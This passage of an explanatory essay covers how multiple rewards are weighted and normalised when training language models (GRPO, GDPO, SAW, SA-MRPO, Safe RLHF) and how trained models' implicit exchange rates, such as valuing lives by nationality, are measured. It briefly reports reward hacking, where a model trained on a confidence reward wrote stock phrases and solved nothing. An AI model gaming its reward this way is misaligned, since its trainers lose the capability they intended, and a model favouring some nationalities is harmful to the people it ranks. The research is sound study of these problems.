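| −2 | 0.5 | −0.73 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.5 | −1.21 | −1.41 |

In the third column, doing well on the first reward instead of badly adds 1.94 to the advantage, and doing well on the second adds 0.48, a ratio of about 4:1. If a point means the same on both scales, the first reward should count for more here, because the gap in points between doing well and doing badly is larger. If the units are arbitrary, the ratio is arbitrary too.

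Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained a small model on maths problems without giving it the solutions. They used two rewards with arbitrary units and gave each a prescribed weight of 0.5. One reward was higher when an answer agreed with the model's other answers to the same problem, and the other was higher when the model was more confident in its own words. When they added the raw rewards before normalising, the confidence reward had 10 to 20 times as much influence on the updates as the agreement reward. Normalising each reward before adding them made their influence roughly equal.

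The imbalance also hurt performance. On a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 69.4% with the raw sum and fell to 46.5% by training step 280. With separate normalisation, accuracy peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% at step 280. A model can easily raise its confidence without getting better at maths. When confidence was the only reward, the model eventually wrote short stock phrases and solved no problems.

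A designer can correct for scale and state a priority in separate steps. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) rewarded summaries for covering the right topics and for having the right length. They estimated each reward's standard deviation on about 5% of the training data, weighted each reward by the inverse of its standard deviation, and then doubled the topic weight. If the standard deviations were 0.05 for topics and 0.2 for length, the prescribed weights would be 8:1 and the effective weights 2:1. Li and colleagues wanted the factor of 2 to reflect a priority, but they chose it by the model's performance on a development set (data kept aside for tuning), so it doesn't reflect an independent judgement that topics matter twice as much.

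### Normalising each reward separately

Adding the rewards before normalising can also hide how much better one answer is than another. Suppose a model writes two answers, and two pass-or-fail rewards score each one. If the first answer fails both checks and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their sample standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer passes both checks instead, the difference between the totals and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same.

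Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, which appeared in January 2026, normalise each reward within the group and then add the results.

| The second answer passes | Total rewards | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages in GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0 and 1 | ±0.71 | ±0.71 |
| Both checks | 0 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±1.41 |

A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. This rescaling preserves the two-to-one ratio between the rows.

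Liu and colleagues also give an example with three answers, in which two pass only the first check and one passes only the second. GRPO gets no training signal from this group because each answer's total reward is 1. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, which is true for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when the weights are equal. The cancellation seems right, since a designer who values the two checks equally has no reason to prefer any of the three answers.

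GDPO usually did better than GRPO in the experiments. The next table shows results for tool calling, where a model must call outside software correctly, and for AIME, a set of competition maths problems. The maths models had a limit of 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models write in.

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
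| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

On AIME, both methods made answers much shorter but less accurate, and accuracy fell less with GDPO. In a coding task with three rewards, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO led to fewer bugs and usually fewer overlong answers.

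GDPO distinguishes more combinations of rewards and also changes the rewards' effective weights. In the tool-calling task, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so normalising them separately probably gave format more influence. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages in the two-answer example then differ (±0.5 and ±1), but in the tool-calling task the model never learned the format. Finer distinctions alone therefore don't seem to explain GDPO's results.

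Moderate changes to the prescribed weights had little effect. In the maths task, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. The share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method, and it rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Writing briefly is much easier than solving hard problems. With equal weights, the model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped.

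Giving the length reward only to correct answers did work. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME then rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this change, lowering the weight on length made answers predictably longer. The new rule rewards brevity only in correct answers, so it is not a weighted sum of correctness and length, and it violates preferential independence. That seems reasonable when a short wrong answer is of no use.

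### What separate normalisation discards

In a group of two answers, GDPO converts the higher score on a reward to +0.71 and the lower to −0.71, whether they differ by 0.01 or by 100, so the reward's natural scale no longer matters. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same normalisation to train models that write several tokens at once, with one reward for correctness and another for the number of tokens written per step. If two answers average 7.0 and 7.1 tokens per step, the faster one gets the same credit for speed as it would if the averages were 3 and 11.

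Hu and colleagues limit this problem by discarding prompts on which the answers have nearly the same speed or none is correct. They introduced this filter because training on such prompts either adds little or encourages fast, wrong answers. The filter also partly restores the natural scale, since a speed difference counts only if it reaches a minimum size.

Normalising rewards separately on each prompt can also make a model worse on every reward. An earlier section described a person who did badly by two moral theories when she rescaled them before each day's choice. The same thing happens in GDPO if the theories are rewards, the two days are two prompts, and each option appears once in the group of answers. GDPO gives the highest advantage to the options she chose. GRPO favours the better options because it adds the raw rewards, which preserves the information about which reward varies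 more across the answers to each prompt.

### How effective weights drift

Effective weights change during training because models learn some rewards faster than others. If answers pass a check with probability p, the standard deviation of that reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half the answers pass and about 0.1 when 99% do. Suppose the correctness and length checks both start with a pass rate of 50%, and the pass rate for length then rises to 99%. With prescribed weights of 1:1 and a plain sum, the effective weights go from 1:1 to about 5:1 in favour of correctness.

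This drift is a change of scale, because the designer's trade-off rate stays the same. One more correct answer still adds as much to the sum as one more answer within the length limit. Length has less influence only because few of the model's answers still exceed the limit.

In GDPO, by contrast, a reward that almost every answer earns keeps its full influence in any group where it varies. If one answer in a group of 16 is too long, it gets a length advantage of −3.75 and the others get 0.25 each. If half the answers are too long, each of those gets only −0.97, so an overlong answer is penalized more when it is rare in its group. At a pass rate of 99%, though, if all prompts are equally hard, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no overlong answers, and length has no influence on the updates from those groups.

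*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the remaining variation in a nearly perfect reward is mostly noise. In one example, normalising each reward separately turns random differences of 0.05 into advantages of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 for a real improvement on another reward, and this reverses the order of two answers. The argument is convincing when a judge scores near-identical summaries slightly differently, but much less so for a pass-or-fail safety check, where the one failure in a hundred may be what the designer wants to eliminate.

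### Reweighting during training

Stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW), a method from He and colleagues, recalculates the weights at every step. It makes each reward's weight proportional to that reward's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across the batch divided by the mean. In the example with pass rates of 50% and 99%, the coefficients are 1 and 0.1, so correctness gets about 91% of the weight. SAW can apply these weights to the raw rewards in GRPO or to the normalised ones in GDPO, and the designer can multiply them by fixed priorities.

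Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, instead measure how close each reward is to its maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, starts from GDPO and multiplies each prescribed weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average of that reward as a fraction of its possible range. A larger γ discounts nearly mastered rewards more strongly, and γ = 0 gives GDPO.

The next table compares the methods when 50% of answers are correct, 99% are within the length limit, and the prescribed weights are 1:1. It assumes that rewards vary as much within each group as across the batch. The last column shows how many correct answers count as much as avoiding one length breach.

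| Method | Effective weights, correctness to length | Correct answers per length breach |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (plain sum) | 5:1 | 1 |
| GDPO | 1:1 | 5 |
| GRPO with SAW | 50:1 | 0.1 |
| GDPO with SAW | 10:1 | 0.5 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 2.7:1 | 1.9 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 19:1 | 0.27 |

Only the plain sum keeps a one-for-one rate between length breaches and wrong answers. GDPO keeps the weights at 1:1 by penalizing each length breach five times as heavily as a wrong answer. With GRPO, SAW increases the drift from 5:1 to 50:1, so it also fails to restore the original balance of influence.

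The reweighting can also change whether training makes a single answer more or less likely. Suppose an answer has an advantage of 1.5 on length and −1 on correctness. With equal weights the total is 0.5, so GDPO makes the answer more likely. At γ = 0.25, SA-MRPO multiplies the two advantages by 0.32 and 0.84, so the total is −0.37 and the answer becomes less likely. Wang and colleagues prove that such a reversal happens at exactly one value of γ, about 0.10 in this example.

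### Results, and whose trade-off they reflect

He and colleagues tested SAW on tool calling and on summaries of Reddit posts.

| Task and model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling accuracy, 1.5B | 32.6% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| Tool-calling accuracy, 3B | 36.3% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 36.6% |
| Summary score out of 20, 1.5B | 18.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

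The gains are small, but the method added less than 3% to the training time, while a rival method that compares the gradients of the different rewards added about 160% to 190%. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations of each model, which does not show how much the results would vary between training runs. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated training with several random seeds on a task where models turn questions into database queries. Adding SAW to GDPO lowered average accuracy from 67.3% to 65.9% for a 3B model and raised it from 71.6% to 72.2% for a 7B model, so the benefit does not seem to be general.

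SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on maths benchmarks, but it exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of them. It never did so in more than 1.7% of answers. These comparisons used one training run per setting. Wang and colleagues also compared several methods over two or three runs each.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
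| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO was far more accurate than GRPO at almost the same answer length, which is a clear improvement. SAW and SA-MRPO were both more accurate than GDPO, but their answers were about 75% longer, so whether they are better depends on how much the designer cares about length. Raising γ from 0.75 to 1 raised the average correctness reward from 0.533 to 0.540 and lowered the average length reward from 0.923 to 0.899. A designer who valued the two rewards equally would consider this worse, since their sum fell from 1.456 to 1.439.

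Both methods therefore replace the designer's fixed trade-off with one that depends on progress so far. SAW combined with GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation and then multiplies it by its coefficient of variation, which is the same as dividing it by its mean. If rewards vary as much within groups as across the batch, each update then pushes towards a higher sum of the logarithms of the average rewards, and so towards a higher product of those averages. Maximising this product gives the Nash bargaining solution with the disagreement point at zero. Changing a reward's units doesn't change which outcome is best, but moving its zero point can, and He and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to a reward changes their weights.

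Such a goal may well be sensible, since it gives each reward diminishing returns. Temporary weights can also be useful if they help training reach a model that scores better under the designer's original weights, much as a teacher may spend more time on a pupil's weakest subject without thinking it the most important. Neither method guarantees this, so the designer has to evaluate the final model with the original weights. Both methods can also waste training on a reward the model cannot learn, because a reward it almost never earns has a high coefficient of variation and plenty of room for improvement. Wang and colleagues add that their method does not prevent the model from getting worse at what it has already mastered.

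### Limits whose prices adjust

A designer who doesn't want safety to slip can set a limit instead of a weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judged the helpfulness and the harmfulness of answers separately, and the researchers trained one model to score each. Training then aimed to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average harm score C at or below a limit d. In practice, the language model maximises

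helpfulness − λ(C − d)

and the training procedure raises the multiplier λ while harm is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while harm is under the limit.

When training settles, the multiplier equals the helpfulness the model would gain per unit if the designer relaxed the limit slightly. Suppose a model trained only for helpfulness would have a harm score of c, and lowering that score to the limit, d, reduces helpfulness by (c − d)² points. The multiplier is then 2(c − d), or zero if c is already within the limit.

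| Harm score without a limit | Limit | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

The multiplier on harm doubles between the first and third rows because the prompts have become more dangerous or the model more prone to harm. The designer's limit is the same in both rows, so a high multiplier is not evidence that the designer cares a lot about safety. In the last row the multiplier is zero, although the designer may care about safety as much as before.

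Dai and colleagues also tried fixed penalties for harm. Very high or very low penalties improved one objective at the expense of the other, and they found that the adjustable multiplier balanced the two better. In principle, a designer who knew the final multiplier in advance could use it as a fixed weight. Huang and colleagues do something similar in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024). They first calculate the multiplier from a formula that uses only the original model's answers, then train once with that weight. But the multiplier suits only the prompts and model for which they calculated it.

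Later work has also changed what the limit applies to. With a limit on average harm, very safe answers to some prompts can make up for dangerous answers to others. In Rectified Policy Optimization, Peng and colleagues (2024) prevent this by penalising unsafe answers prompt by prompt. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, instead use multipliers to train towards a target level for each reward, beyond which a higher score no longer means a better answer. This gives a designer another way to reduce a reward's influence once it reaches an explicitly chosen level.

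### Trade-off rates in trained models

The weights developers prescribe do not determine every trade-off a trained model makes. For example, nobody sets a weight for lives in one country against lives in another, but a model will often choose between them if asked. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of several hundred. They fitted a utility with some random variation to each outcome, so a larger difference in utility means a more consistent choice. The choices of larger models formed fewer cycles and fitted a single utility function better.

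To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity N of each good and fitted the curve

utility = a · ln N + b

with separate values of a and b for each good. Two quantities are worth the same to the model if their utilities are equal. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would exchange about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

An exchange rate of ten to one can reflect only a slight preference about nationality. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. Suppose a is 0.1, on a scale where a utility difference of 0.23 means that the model chooses the better outcome 59% of the time. The model then chooses saving ten Americans over saving one only 59% of the time. If it also chooses saving one Japanese person over saving one American 59% of the time, the exchange rate is ten to one.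 If it instead chose the ten Americans over the one 99% of the time, the same exchange rate would reflect a very strong preference about nationality. The rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the model's choices depend on the number of lives saved.

The same formula makes exchange rates sensitive to wording. Mazeika and colleagues report that utilities correlated strongly across wordings and languages. But when a = 0.1, rewording that shifts one country's utility by 0.1 multiplies the exchange rate by 2.7, even if the overall correlation hardly changes.

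The order of the options also matters. Suppose a model picks outcome X 90% of the time when X comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second. Each order alone suggests a strong preference, but in opposite directions. Mazeika and colleagues ask in both orders and average the results, which gives 55% here. They interpret a habit of choosing the first or second option as a sign of indifference. That is reasonable if the two order effects cancel exactly, but here the average is still 5 percentage points above 50%, which would become an exchange rate of about 3.5 to one with *a* = 0.1.

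Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much such results depend on the design of the questions. Format changes that should not have mattered often changed the models' answers substantially. They also revisited the comparison of lives in different countries and found that GPT-4o mostly treated the lives as equal when it could give a neutral answer. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles that models endorse with their choices in concrete situations, and found that small changes to a prompt could reverse a choice.

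These tests are evidence against treating ten to one as a fixed property of GPT-4o, but they don't show that its choices are random. A model that answers "equal" when it can, and leans slightly towards one country when it can't, may behave like the person who accepts any rate between $200 and $400 for a free day. Forcing it to choose produces a single number even if it has no settled rate. The slight lean could still matter if developers used the model in a system that had to rank people and offered no neutral option. To predict its effect, they would need to test the model with the wording and option order that the system would use.
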